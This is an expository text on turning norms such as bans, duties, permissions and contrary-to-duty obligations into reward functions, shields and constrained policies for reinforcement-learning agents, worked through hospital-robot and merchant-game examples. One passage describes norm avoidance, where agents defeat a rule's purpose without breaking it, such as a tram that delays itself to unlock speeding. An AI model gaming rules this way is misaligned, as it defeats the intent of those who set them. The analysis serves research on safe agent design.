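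Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. For instance, if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the robot can calculate how many tries are enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin also conjecture that the relaxed objectives used in the remedies can be learned with a guarantee once their parameters are fixed. But the guarantee would cover only the relaxed objective, and the parameter values at which that objective agrees with the formula depend on the unknown probabilities.

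### Training episodes come to an end

Dargasz notes that agents usually train in episodes of limited length, even if they will later run continuously. An episode of T steps has no rewards after step T, so an obligation still open at that point counts as failed in training. This turns F p into "p within T steps", adding a deadline that the norm doesn't contain.

A version of LTL for finite traces, often written LTLf, makes the change explicit. Its operators range only over the states up to the last one:

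| Formula | Meaning on an endless trace | Meaning on a trace that ends |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬p | p never happens | p does not happen before the end |
| F p | p happens at some time | p happens before the end |
| G F p | p happens infinitely often | p is true in the last state |
| F G p | from some point on, p is always true | p is true in the last state |

The last two rows coincide because "p now or later" must still hold in the last state, and since no state follows it, p must hold there. A duty to keep making deliveries forever becomes a duty to be making one when the episode ends. Bozkurt and colleagues mention that designers can translate finite-trace formulas directly into rewards, which makes the formulas convenient for tasks that end.

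The artificial deadline can produce the wrong policy for tasks that don't end. Suppose the robot that has to file a report trains in 100-step episodes, knows the step number, and is penalized at the end if the report is missing. It learns to file on step 100. If it then runs continuously and gets no signal that the end has come, it may never file. The deadline also weakens prohibitions, because violations after the episode ends aren't penalized. A robot that must never let its battery run flat has no reason to recharge on step 95 if the charge will last until step 100.

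Ending episodes at random prevents the robot from waiting until the last step, but brings back the false urgency. If filing carries a penalty of 1, a missing report carries a larger penalty, and the episode has the same probability of ending after each step, the robot does best to file at once, because waiting only adds a chance of the larger penalty. A constant chance of ending affects the robot's plans in the same way as discounting.

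### Blocking actions instead of pricing them

For safety properties, a designer can avoid choosing a penalty by using a shield to block unsafe actions. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, describes how earlier researchers built a shield from a formula in the safety fragment of LTL. They translated the formula into an automaton and treated the result as a game. In each state, the environment chooses first, then the agent, and the agent wins if it visits only safe states.

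One solves the game by working backwards from the violations. Suppose the floor in front of the isolation ward is so slippery that a robot standing there may slide into the ward no matter what it does.

1. Mark the ward as unsafe.
2. Mark the slippery cell, because the robot can't be sure of staying out of the ward from there.
3. Mark any cell from which every available move might lead to a marked cell, and repeat until there are no more to mark.

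The shield then allows only moves that are certain to end in an unmarked cell. In the two-route example, it blocks the step into the ward, so the robot goes around, however much the delivery is worth.

Dargasz distinguishes a pre-shield, which filters out unsafe actions before the agent chooses, from a post-shield, which checks the agent's choice and, if necessary, replaces it with a default action or the agent's next best safe one. Neufeld's "normative supervisor" is a rule-based post-shield that uses a theorem prover to determine at each step which actions comply with the agent's obligations.

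Either way, the shield generally has to stay in place after training. The agent may never have experienced the consequences of entering the ward, so its policy can be unsafe without the shield. Hasanbeig and colleagues list this as a drawback compared with building the formula into the reward, where the agent learns the norm as part of its policy.

A shield can also enforce an obligation with a deadline. If the robot has to file its report within five steps, the shield lets it wait until step 5 and then blocks every action except filing. The result is the same as with the penalty, but the designer doesn't have to choose c. If the obligation has no deadline, there is no step at which the shield has to block the other actions.

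Shields of this kind are designed for the worst case, which is a problem if an action can always fail. When each attempt to file succeeds with probability 0.8, five failures in a row are possible, so the robot can't be sure of winning the game and no first move counts as safe. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use constraints on probabilities instead. A norm might require that the robot stay out of the ward with probability at least 0.99. The reward represents only the robot's task, and their algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the norm. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, but not necessarily the best policy overall. The designer has to choose the required probability but no longer has to set a penalty for violations.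 Makarova and Abbas concede that such thresholds can seem arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components.

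## What should a reward function do with a permission?

An agent breaks no norm by using a permission or by leaving it unused, so a designer has no violation to penalize and no fulfilment to reward. But a permission that lifts a ban should still affect what the agent does.

Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the isolation ward but permits it to enter while a green light above the door is on. The designer can leave the reward as it is, add a bonus for entering while the light is on, or cancel the penalty for entering at those times.

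### Nothing, a bonus or a cancelled penalty

In the two-route example, the delivery is worth 7.29 through the ward and 5.90 around it. The penalty for entering is 5, which lowers the return by 4.5 when applied on step 2, and the bonus is 2, which raises it by 1.8. The table also covers another floor plan, in which the ward lies on the longer route. In that plan, the robot enters the ward on step 2 and delivers on step 6, while the route around the ward delivers on step 4. The light is on throughout.

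| What the designer does | Ward on the shorter route | Ward on the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the penalty in place | 2.79 through, 5.90 around: stays out | 1.40 through, 7.29 around: stays out |
| replaces the penalty with a bonus | 9.09 through, 5.90 around: enters | 7.70 through, 7.29 around: enters |
| cancels the penalty | 7.29 through, 5.90 around: enters | 5.90 through, 7.29 around: stays out |

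If the designer leaves the penalty in place, the robot behaves as if the light were off, so the permission has no effect. Leaving the reward unchanged is right only if there was no ban to begin with. In a hospital with no rule about the ward, a permission to enter it shouldn't change the robot's behaviour, and a reward of zero doesn't affect it.

The bonus turns the permission into an incentive. On the second floor plan, if the bonus exceeds about 1.54, the robot takes the longer route into an isolation ward just to collect it. A bonus of 1 would give the right route on both floor plans, but only because the detour happens to reduce the rest of the robot's reward by more than that. If the two routes were equally long, any bonus would draw the robot into the ward.

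Cancelling the penalty gives the right result on both floor plans. The robot goes through the ward if and only if that route is shorter.

### A guard on the penalty

Let w mean "the robot is in the ward" and g "the green light is on". The ban with its exception is G(¬g → ¬w), and the reward machine is as follows.

| State | Label it reads | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | w and not g | violated | −5 |
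| clean | anything else | clean | 0 |
| violated | anything | violated | 0 |

The machine for the plain ban is the same except that its penalty transition requires only w. The permission adds the guard "and not g" to that transition. If the permission depended on an earlier event, such as a nurse's all-clear, the machine would need another state to record that event.

The robot also has to see the light. Suppose it can't, and the light is on half the time at random. The expected penalty on step 2 is 2.25, so the ward route is worth 5.04 and the robot always goes around. With a penalty of 3, the ward route is worth 5.94 and the robot always enters, even when the light is off. The machine rewards each run correctly in both cases, but the robot can't adjust its route because it can't tell when it has permission to enter.

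### Why priorities come first

A guard must be either true or false of every label the reward machine reads. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that no machine may enter the ward during a quarantine, and let q mean "there is a quarantine". The rulebook doesn't specify whether a machine may enter if the light is on during a quarantine. The transition's guard is w ∧ (¬g ∨ q) if the quarantine rule prevails and w ∧ ¬g if the permission does. A rulebook can contain both rules without ranking them, but a reward machine outputs exactly one number on each transition, so someone has to rank the rules before building it.

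Giving each norm its own number and adding them up still ranks the norms, but the sizes of the numbers decide which one prevails, perhaps without the designer noticing. With −5 for the ban, +5 for the permission and −3 for the quarantine rule, entering under a green light during a quarantine gives a reward of −3. The ward route is worth 4.59, and the robot stays out. If the designer had chosen −1 for the quarantine rule, the route would be worth 6.39 and the robot would go in.

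Defeasible deontic logic makes the ranking explicit. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right at one if it is safe. To apply this, a program also needs rules stating that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The logic represents the permission as a "defeater", a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

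During training, a theorem prover checks each action the agent takes and penalizes the agent only if it can prove the action is forbidden. For a safe right turn, the permission blocks the proof, so the penalty is zero. This has the same effect as a guard, except that the prover repeats the check at each step. Neufeld also keeps the penalties separate from the task reward, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each. In experiments with a simplified Pac-Man that had to avoid eating ghosts, this worked whatever the size of the penalty.

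### Compiling the norms in advance

Neufeld and colleagues' synthesis algorithm needs the prover only before training. But its list of bad states is wrong when norms concern actions, because the labels describe only states. A driver at a red light must stop, but the label "at a red light" doesn't show whether the driver is stopping, so the algorithm lists the state as bad even though the driver can comply. It also leaves "driving" off the list, although drinking while driving breaks a rule.

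A second pass therefore adds each possible action to the facts and runs the prover again. If an action would fulfil every obligation in a listed state, the algorithm removes the state from the list and makes the action mandatory there. If an action would break a rule in a state that isn't listed, the algorithm prohibits the action there. The formulas can contain only state labels, so they represent an action by the states before and after it.

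Both passes take exponential time. Neufeld and colleagues' test game has 29 labels, so a literal search would cover 2²⁹ combinations, or about 537 million. Most of these are impossible, such as those that put a tree and a rock in the same cell.

In the game, a merchant crosses a forest to a market and earns rewards for cutting wood from trees, digging ore from rocks, picking them up and delivering them. The "Environmentally Friendly Merchant" has these norms:

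- It must be environmentally friendly.
- Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
- The merchant may pick up wood if it isn't carrying any.

Let s mean "the merchant is standing at cut wood", h "it is carrying wood" and k "it has just collected something here". The algorithm's output is equivalent to

G((s ∧ h) → X ¬k)

Without the permission, the condition would be s alone. The permission adds h, just as the green light added a guard to the penalty. The best compliant path brings exactly one piece of wood to market. On the way, the merchant also cuts other wood and leaves it behind, because the game rewards cutting too.

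In a harder version, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, but if the merchant may pick up wood, the merchant may also cut it. One permission depends on another, as in Governatori's Privacy Act example. The prover resolves this dependency before it produces any formula. With t for "the merchant is standing at a tree", the output gains a second part, G((t ∧ h) → X ¬s). The merchant now cuts and collects wood from only one tree.

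The second part is too broad because it counts as cutting any case where the merchant is at a tree and then at cut wood. If wood were already lying in the next cell, a merchant carrying wood could not walk there from the tree, even though walking there cuts nothing down.

Both formulas are safety properties by the standard definition, because a single forbidden pair of consecutive states completes a bad prefix. A formula in what the paper calls the "safety fragment" need not be a safety property in this sense, because the fragment also includes formulas with F.

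Neufeld and colleagues chose the merchant's best compliant paths by hand, because the software for turning these formulas into shields was still under development. The paths matched the behaviour of an agent under their normative supervisor, which removes forbidden actions at each step. This is evidence that the formulas describe the right paths, at least on this map, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn from the formulas.

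### Permissions as payments

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan did train a merchant in a later experiment, reported in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). They gave each norm its own automaton and reward. The ban on cutting wood deducts 100 points whenever the merchant cuts wood, and the permission to cut wood when carrying none returns 100 points whenever the merchant uses it. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant cut wood exactly once on its way to market.

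This design keeps the permission as a separate entry, which a guard doesn't, so a designer can remove it without rewriting the ban. But the payments cancel only if every use of the permission meets exactly one penalty of the same size:

| Norms that apply to the act | Separate payments | Guarded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| one ban, one permission | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 |
| one ban, two permissions | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
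| two bans, one permission from both | −100 − 100 + 100 = −100 | 0 |
| one permission, after the ban's repeal | 100 | 0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the permission becomes a bonus. The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make because deleting a ban seems to make the permission harmless. The method therefore suits only permissions that are exceptions to a current ban. Its designers intended it only for these, and they point out that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā also recognizes only this kind.

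The reward function penalizes violations because a reward for every compliant step would give the merchant a reason to prolong its run. In one example with a discount factor of 0.9, a merchant banned from cutting wood can linger among bandits to collect more of these rewards. The reward per step would have to be above 103.1 to stop the merchant from cutting wood and below 60.0 to stop it from lingering, so no value works. A permission that makes an exception to the ban would add to the problem, because the formula is also satisfied whenever the permission is in force.

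In the 2024 version, the designers found suitable reward values by trial and error, and they had to retrain the agent whenever the norms changed, even if the only change was the repeal of a permission. A 2025 follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), identifies both as weaknesses and addresses them by treating each norm as a separate objective.

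### Exceptions that the agent brings about

Cancelling a penalty gives the agent a reason to make the exception apply. Suppose the robot can switch on the green light itself, at the cost of one extra step. It then delivers on step 5 for a return of 6.56, more than the 5.90 for going around. This is fine if the switch is a way of asking for permission, but if the light is supposed to mean that the ward is free of infection, the robot has defeated the purpose of the ban without receiving a penalty.

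An agent can get round the purpose of a norm without directly violating it, which *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls norm avoidance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds.

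To remedy this, Alcaraz has the agent learn several estimates and rank them. In the simplest version, the agent first minimizes violations, then minimizes its use of exceptions it is responsible for, and only then maximizes its reward. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The tram, for example, is responsible for being late because it could have left on time.

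Alcaraz tested this on six small, deterministic cases. An agent that only maximized reward behaved correctly in one case. Agents using the simplest version of the remedy did so in four, and those using its two refinements did so in five and six respectively. Alcaraz wrote both the cases and the remedies, so the results show that the definitions do what he intended, but not that they would work in a large environment.

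In one of the cases, a self-driving car may use the pavement if the road is completely blocked. An obstacle that the car did not cause blocks the road, but the car could take a longer route. Alcaraz counts only the longer route as correct. By that standard, the robot should go around the ward even when the light is on, but under the guarded penalty it goes through.

The right choice depends on what the permission is for. A permission to drive on the pavement is a last resort, but a green light on a door may just mean that the way is open. A designer who wants the permitted route to be a last resort can lower the penalty instead of cancelling it. With a penalty of 2 while the light is on, the ward route is worth 5.49, so the robot takes the detour if there is one. Otherwise it goes through the ward, because that is still worth more than delivering nothing.

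### Permitted acts and unregulated acts

A reward of zero can't distinguish an act the hospital has explicitly permitted from one that no norm mentions. The robot may do both, so this doesn't matter until the hospital adds a prohibition.

Suppose the hospital has explicitly permitted the robot to make deliveries on the second floor. No rule mentions the staff kitchen or the lift, which is the robot's only way up.

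| Act | Reward now | What a new ban on the act would do |
|---|---|---|
| deliver on the second floor | 0 | contradict an explicit permission |
| ride the lift | 0 | make the permission to deliver upstairs useless |
| enter the kitchen | 0 | conflict with nothing |

Logicians distinguish a kind of permission for each row. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) separates negative (weak) permission from two kinds of positive permission, static and dynamic. All three acts are negatively permitted. Delivering on the second floor is also statically permitted, because a norm grants it. Riding the lift is also dynamically permitted. Piazza and Sabatini explain that an act is dynamically permitted if prohibiting it would block the exercise of an explicit permission.

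Someone who has only the reward machine can't recover these differences. If a designer adds a penalty for riding the lift, the robot stops delivering to the second floor, and nothing in the machine shows that the change has made a permission useless. To detect the problem, the designer has to keep the original norms and check the new ban against them before rebuilding the machine.

Some recent systems don't record permissions as norms. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), which describes a way to build shields, defines a function that assigns 1 to each action that is permissible in a given state and 0 to every other action. An action gets a 1 whether someone has authorized it or nobody has objected to it. The apple-pickers of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan learn only prohibitions and obligations, so they cannot learn that their society has explicitly permitted something. Both omissions are harmless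 for an agent that only needs to choose its next action under fixed rules.

### Options that must stay open

Some permissions require that an option remain available. Suppose the lift must stay available to the robot even if the robot never rides it. If the labels record only the robot's location, a robot that stays in the corridor produces the same trace whether the lift is locked or unlocked, so any reward machine gives the same reward in both cases.

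Averaging over many runs doesn't help, because a policy's expected return depends only on the traces it produces and their probabilities. If the policy never uses the lift, locking the lift doesn't change either, so the expected return stays the same.

The designer can add a label for "the lift is unlocked" and penalize every state without it. This turns the permission into a maintenance obligation, and it works for a single door. For a more complicated option, such as being able to reach any bed within ten steps, someone has to compute in advance which states offer the option. The reward machine then reads the result.

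Makarova and Abbas explicitly count permissions among norms. They avoid this limit on rewards because they keep their constraints separate from the reward and write them in a probabilistic branching-time logic.

### Testing with and without the permission

A log of the robot's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether its training took a permission into account. If the robot goes around the ward while the light is on, it may have ignored the permission or had no use for it. If it goes through, the penalty may have been too small to keep it out even without the permission.

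The way to find out is to train the robot twice, once with the permission and once without it, and keep everything else the same. On the floor plan with the ward on the shorter route and the light on, there are three likely results:

| Without the permission | With the permission | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| goes around | goes through | the permission has lifted the ban |
| goes around | goes around | the permission has had no effect |
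| goes through | goes through | the penalty was too small to enforce the ban |

The second result suggests a fault here, because the ward route is worth more once the penalty is gone. The designer may have left the penalty in place, or the robot may never have tried the ward under a green light during training. The third result occurs with a penalty of 1, because the ward route is then worth 6.39 even without the permission.

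The first result doesn't prove the reward is right, because a bonus for using the permission would produce it too. So the designer has to repeat the comparison on the floor plan where the ward lies on the longer route. There the permission is useless, and the robot should stay out in both runs. If it enters only when it has the permission, the reward contains an incentive to use the permission.

Training is partly random, so one pair of runs may differ by chance. A designer who knows the environment well enough to compute the best policy for each reward machine can avoid this problem by comparing those two policies. This comparison also separates faults in the reward from faults in the learning. If the computed policies differ as they should but the trained robots behave alike, the reward machine is sound and the robot needs more or better training.

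## What does the reward tell an agent that has already broken a prohibition?

Once the robot has entered the isolation ward, G ¬w is false for the whole trace, and the reward machine stays in its "violated" state, where every transition gives 0. From then on, only the task reward affects what the robot does.

Suppose the robot enters the ward at step 2 while carrying a patient's medicine. It can go straight to the patient and deliver the medicine at step 4, or stop to disinfect itself and deliver it at step 6. As before, the penalty is 5, the delivery is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9.

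| After entering the ward | Penalty | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight to the patient | −4.50 | 7.29 | 2.79 |
| disinfects itself first | −4.50 | 5.90 | 1.40 |

The penalty is the same in both rows, so the robot goes straight to the patient with contaminated wheels, and even a penalty of a million wouldn't change that. Further entries add no penalty, so the robot has no reason to stay out of the ward for the rest of its shift.

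Real rulebooks usually include rules for agents that have already broken a prohibition. For example, a hospital that bans robots from the ward will also have a rule about what a robot must do if it has been inside. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it comes into force when the robot violates the ban.

### Gentle murder

The philosopher James Forrester published a classic example in 1984, in *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan*. It has two norms:

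- You must not kill.
- If you kill, you must kill gently.

The example is a problem for standard deontic logic. Nobody can kill gently without killing, so in that logic a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill. Anyone who kills therefore has both a duty to kill and a duty not to, which the logic rules out.

Compliance formulas have a different problem. The norms rank three outcomes, but a formula is only ever true or false. With k for "the agent kills" and g for "the agent is gentle", the two candidates are G ¬k for full compliance and G(k → g) for weak compliance:

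| Outcome | G ¬k | G(k → g) |
|---|---|---|
| no killing | true | true |
| gentle killing | false | true |
| cruel killing | false | false |

Once an agent trained on G ¬k has killed, it has no reason to be gentle. Training it on G(k → g) instead would discourage only killing that isn't gentle, so the agent would have no reason to avoid killing gently.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens with contrary-to-duty obligations in general. Their two propositions concern a primary duty, "p when q", and a secondary duty, "r when q is true and p is false". Both propositions hold provided that no other obligation conflicts with these two duties.

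Removing the secondary duty from the norms leaves an equivalent formula for full compliance (Proposition 1). A trace that always fulfils the primary duty never triggers the secondary one, so the trace cannot violate the secondary duty. In the murder example, G ¬k ∧ G(k → g) is equivalent to G ¬k.

Proposition 2 is that the formula for weak compliance is equivalent to the one for the same norms without the primary duty. (Neufeld and colleagues count fully compliant traces as weakly compliant too.) This proposition needs two further conditions:

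- **No other norm depends on the primary duty being in force.** Suppose a third rule requires everyone who has a duty not to kill to hand in their weapons. Deleting the ban on killing would then remove that requirement as well.
- **The secondary duty has no fallback of its own.** Suppose that anyone who kills cruelly must confess. A cruel killer who confesses is not weakly compliant, because only gentleness makes up for breaking the ban on killing. If someone deletes the ban, the only broken duty left is the duty to be gentle. Confession makes up for that, so the same trace becomes weakly compliant.

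Weak compliance is a reasonable aim in Governatori's Privacy Act example, where destroying the information is a legal defence, but a bad one in the gentle murder example. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, the second norm there is not supposed to permit anyone to kill gently.

### The Pacifist Merchant

Neufeld and colleagues also show the problem in their merchant game, where bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by unloading its inventory and handing it over. The "Pacifist Merchant" has a primary duty to avoid dangerous areas and a secondary duty to negotiate if it is in one.

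On this map, the merchant can't reach the market without crossing at least one dangerous area. Later it can choose between a more rewarding route through a second dangerous area and a safe way around. The intended behaviour is to cross the first area, unload there, and avoid the second.

With z for "the merchant is in a dangerous area" and e for "its inventory is empty", the results are:

| Method | Requirement | Path |
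|---|---|---|
| full compliance | G ¬z | stays at home |
| weak compliance | G(z → (¬e ∧ X e)) | crosses both dangerous areas |
| normative supervisor | reasons about the norms at each step | crosses the first area and avoids the second |

The synthesis algorithm always aims at full compliance. For this merchant, it produced G ¬z and three redundant requirements about being in danger with wood, with ore and with both. To get the weak formula, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the primary duty before running the algorithm, as Proposition 2 suggests. They again chose the best path for each formula by hand.

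The weak formula also wrongly requires the merchant to be carrying something whenever it is in danger, because it represents "unload" as a change from a full inventory to an empty one. A merchant that arrives with nothing to hand over therefore violates the formula.

The supervisor does better because it has access to the norms themselves. If every available action would violate a norm, it selects the "lesser evil". But it doesn't plan ahead, so if the merchant had to choose the safe route several steps before reaching the danger, the supervisor would let the merchant miss the turn.

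### Graded penalties

Two formulas with separate penalties can rank not killing, killing gently and killing cruelly, whereas a single formula can only divide these outcomes into two groups. Suppose an agent loses 10 for killing and another 5 for killing cruelly. The outcomes then score 0, −10 and −15, which is the intended order. An agent that can't avoid killing therefore has a reason to kill gently.

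The penalties still have to compete with the task. Suppose killing brings the agent a gain of 12:

| Outcome | Penalties | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no killing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gentle killing | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| cruel killing | −15 | 12 | −3 |

The agent kills gently, just as it would under the weak formula. To prevent this, the penalty for killing must exceed the gain from killing. The additional penalty for cruelty must also exceed the additional gain from cruelty. If a cruel killing were worth 18, it would score 3 and become the best choice.

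The contaminated robot needs the same treatment. Let f mean "the robot disinfects itself" and d "the robot delivers the medicine". The reward machine below has no permanent violation state:

| State | Label it reads | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean or contaminated | w | contaminated | −5 |
| contaminated | f | clean | 0 |
| contaminated | d | contaminated | −2 |
| either | anything else | same state | 0 |

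Going straight to the patient is now worth 1.33 and disinfecting first is worth 1.40, so the robot disinfects itself first. Any penalty above 1.90 for a contaminated delivery has this effect. The robot gets no bonus for disinfecting itself, so it has no incentive to enter the ward to collect one.

This machine returns to "clean" after a violation, so it tracks the robot's current duties and no longer tracks whether G ¬w is true.

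### Penalties that can recur

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* uses graded penalties of this kind to train the merchant that learned to cut wood only once. Neufeld and colleagues adapted the restraining bolt, which originally rewarded an agent for satisfying temporal formulas, so that each norm's automaton penalizes violations.

The Pacifist Merchant loses 5 units of reward for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when bandits attack it there. This time the merchant learned its path by itself. After training, it crossed the first dangerous area, unloaded, and avoided the second, even though the route through the second offered more resources.

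However, the experiment also forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it couldn't produce the unwanted result under full compliance, where the merchant stays at home. The experiment shows that separate penalties can enforce both duties on a journey, but not that they would make the merchant set out.

This required a change to the automata. The formula for violating the first duty is F z, "the merchant is in danger at some time", which stays true once it becomes true. An ordinary automaton for F z would therefore apply the penalty at every later step, wherever the merchant went. Neufeld and colleagues note that the merchant would then have entered the second area, because doing so would add nothing to the total penalty.

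They solve this by resetting the automaton after each violation, so a penalty applies only when the merchant violates the norm again. A merchant that stays in danger for three steps loses 15, so it has a reason to leave quickly.

Maintenance obligations need a different reset. Suppose a nurse orders the robot to stay out of the ward until the all-clear. If the automaton went back to its starting state after a violation, it would lose its record of the order. It therefore goes back only to the state just before the violation, where the duty is still in force.

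A larger penalty does not mean that a duty matters more. Avoiding danger is the merchant's primary duty, but violating it carries a penalty of only 5 per step, compared with 120 for violating the fallback duty to unload. A duty needs a large penalty when the agent has a lot to gain by violating it, and the merchant keeps its goods by refusing to unload. The penalties also add up, so 25 steps in danger bring a total penalty of 125, more than the penalty for one refusal to unload.

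### Ranking the norms instead of pricing them

Hand-tuned penalties make it hard to enforce a hierarchy of norms. Neufeld and colleagues use separate objectives in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, which lets them introduce "ordered" restraining bolts.

A strict ranking would solve the problem of the profitable murder. If the agent first minimizes killings, then cruelty, and considers its task only to break ties, no gain from the task can make a gentle killing worthwhile. The order of the two norms matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain gentle killing and a 10% risk of a cruel one. It takes the risk if it minimizes killings first, but chooses the certain killing if it minimizes cruelty first.

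But a strict ranking can also bring back the problem of the merchant that stays at home. If avoiding danger comes before every other aim and the merchant may stay at home, it will never leave for the market. Whether this is a fault depends on the norm. A ban on killing should probably outrank any profit, but a merchant's duty to avoid danger may be meant to give way when there is no safe route to the market.

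### Keeping the ban in force after a violation

The logic of Soldà and colleagues is a version of temporal equilibrium logic, which combines LTL with default rules that hold unless there is evidence against them. Its states include the obligations in force. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that an act can never be both obligatory and forbidden, which this logic weakens. An act can be both in a state where it is settled whether the act takes place, because the agent has then violated either the obligation or the prohibition.

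Their treatment of gentle murder produces the following trace:

| State | What happens | Norms in force |
|---|---|---|
| first | nothing | killing is forbidden |
| second | the agent kills | killing is forbidden, killing gently is obligatory, killing is obligatory |
| third onwards | nothing | killing is forbidden |

The ban on killing remains in force after the agent violates it, so a second killing would be a second violation. A designer who used these states to generate rewards should attach numbers only to violations, because in the second state the agent fulfils an obligation to kill, and a bonus for every fulfilled obligation would reward the killing.

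In many deontic logics, a duty to pay by January implies a duty to pay by any later date, so one missed payment could count as several violations. Soldà and colleagues avoid this by using a template for each temporal obligation, which prevents the logic from deriving obligations with other deadlines.

They apply the logic to rules for a pandemic:

- Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative.
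- Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before they test negative.
- Anyone who is violating the duty to quarantine must not report that they are in quarantine.
- Anyone who violates the duty to quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month.

Suppose someone tests positive in quarantine, puts off reporting it and then leaves. If they are still out when they test negative, reporting is both obligatory and forbidden at that moment, so they violate a norm either way. The logic can represent this conflict, provided that the trace specifies whether they report.

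The fine is a secondary duty with a deadline, so a reward machine could penalize someone for missing it. But one payment is enough even if the person broke quarantine on five days, much as one month's rent cleared six months' arrears in the earlier formula. A separate penalty for each day would distinguish five days of violations from one.

Soldà and colleagues do not train an agent, and they leave the implementation to future work. Deciding whether a set of rules in their logic is satisfiable can take memory exponential in the size of the rules. For a restricted class of rules that covers all their examples, polynomial memory is enough, and the rules translate compactly into LTL. The translation keeps the deontic part of the logic as extra labels for the obligations in force.

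### Obligations derived from the best policy

A policy specifies an action in every state, including those the agent reaches by violating a norm. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this property in a logic called expected act utilitarianism, in which an agent ought to bring about a result if every policy with the highest expected reward ensures it.

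Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise sends the drone in another direction. A large reward at a checkpoint gives the drone a duty to reach the checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. If the wind blows it north towards a playground, it has a secondary duty to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They checked this by forcing the drone north and then testing what its best policy would achieve from there.

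This test is useful for any agent with a contrary-to-duty obligation, because an agent that rarely violates the primary duty will rarely show how it behaves afterwards. Starting some training episodes just after a violation would also give the agent practice in those states.

In this logic, though, the duties come from the reward. If the reward made flying over the playground the best action, the drone would have a duty to do it. The check therefore shows what the reward already implies, so a designer still needs another source for the norms.

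Shea-Blymyer and Abbas address this with a second algorithm, which adjusts a policy to satisfy a given norm without changing the reward. They required the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75. The best policy for the task alone had an expected reward of 142. Weighting the norm and the task equally in each update brought the probability close to 1 but reduced the expected reward below 110. The better method improved compliance whenever the probability was below 0.75 and the task reward otherwise. This kept the probability near 0.75 and the expected reward at almost 120.

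In a test of a similar method on 24 random grids, the norm was to avoid cells with coins. When a shield blocked violations during training and the agent learned only from the task reward, its probability of complying without the shield fell below 0.2 on average.

Makarova and Abbas build the norm into each step of policy improvement. In each state, their algorithm considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough. In one test, on a six-state grid, a robot has to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85. The best policy does this with probability 0.9. With random exploration to help it escape local optima, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

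If the robot enters the hazard, its probability of complying is 0 whatever it does next. The algorithm then allows every action and chooses among them by the task reward, so the robot is in the same position as one whose reward machine has reached "violated". To guide it from there, the designer has to add a constraint for those states, such as requiring the robot to leave the hazard within two steps with probability at least 0.9.
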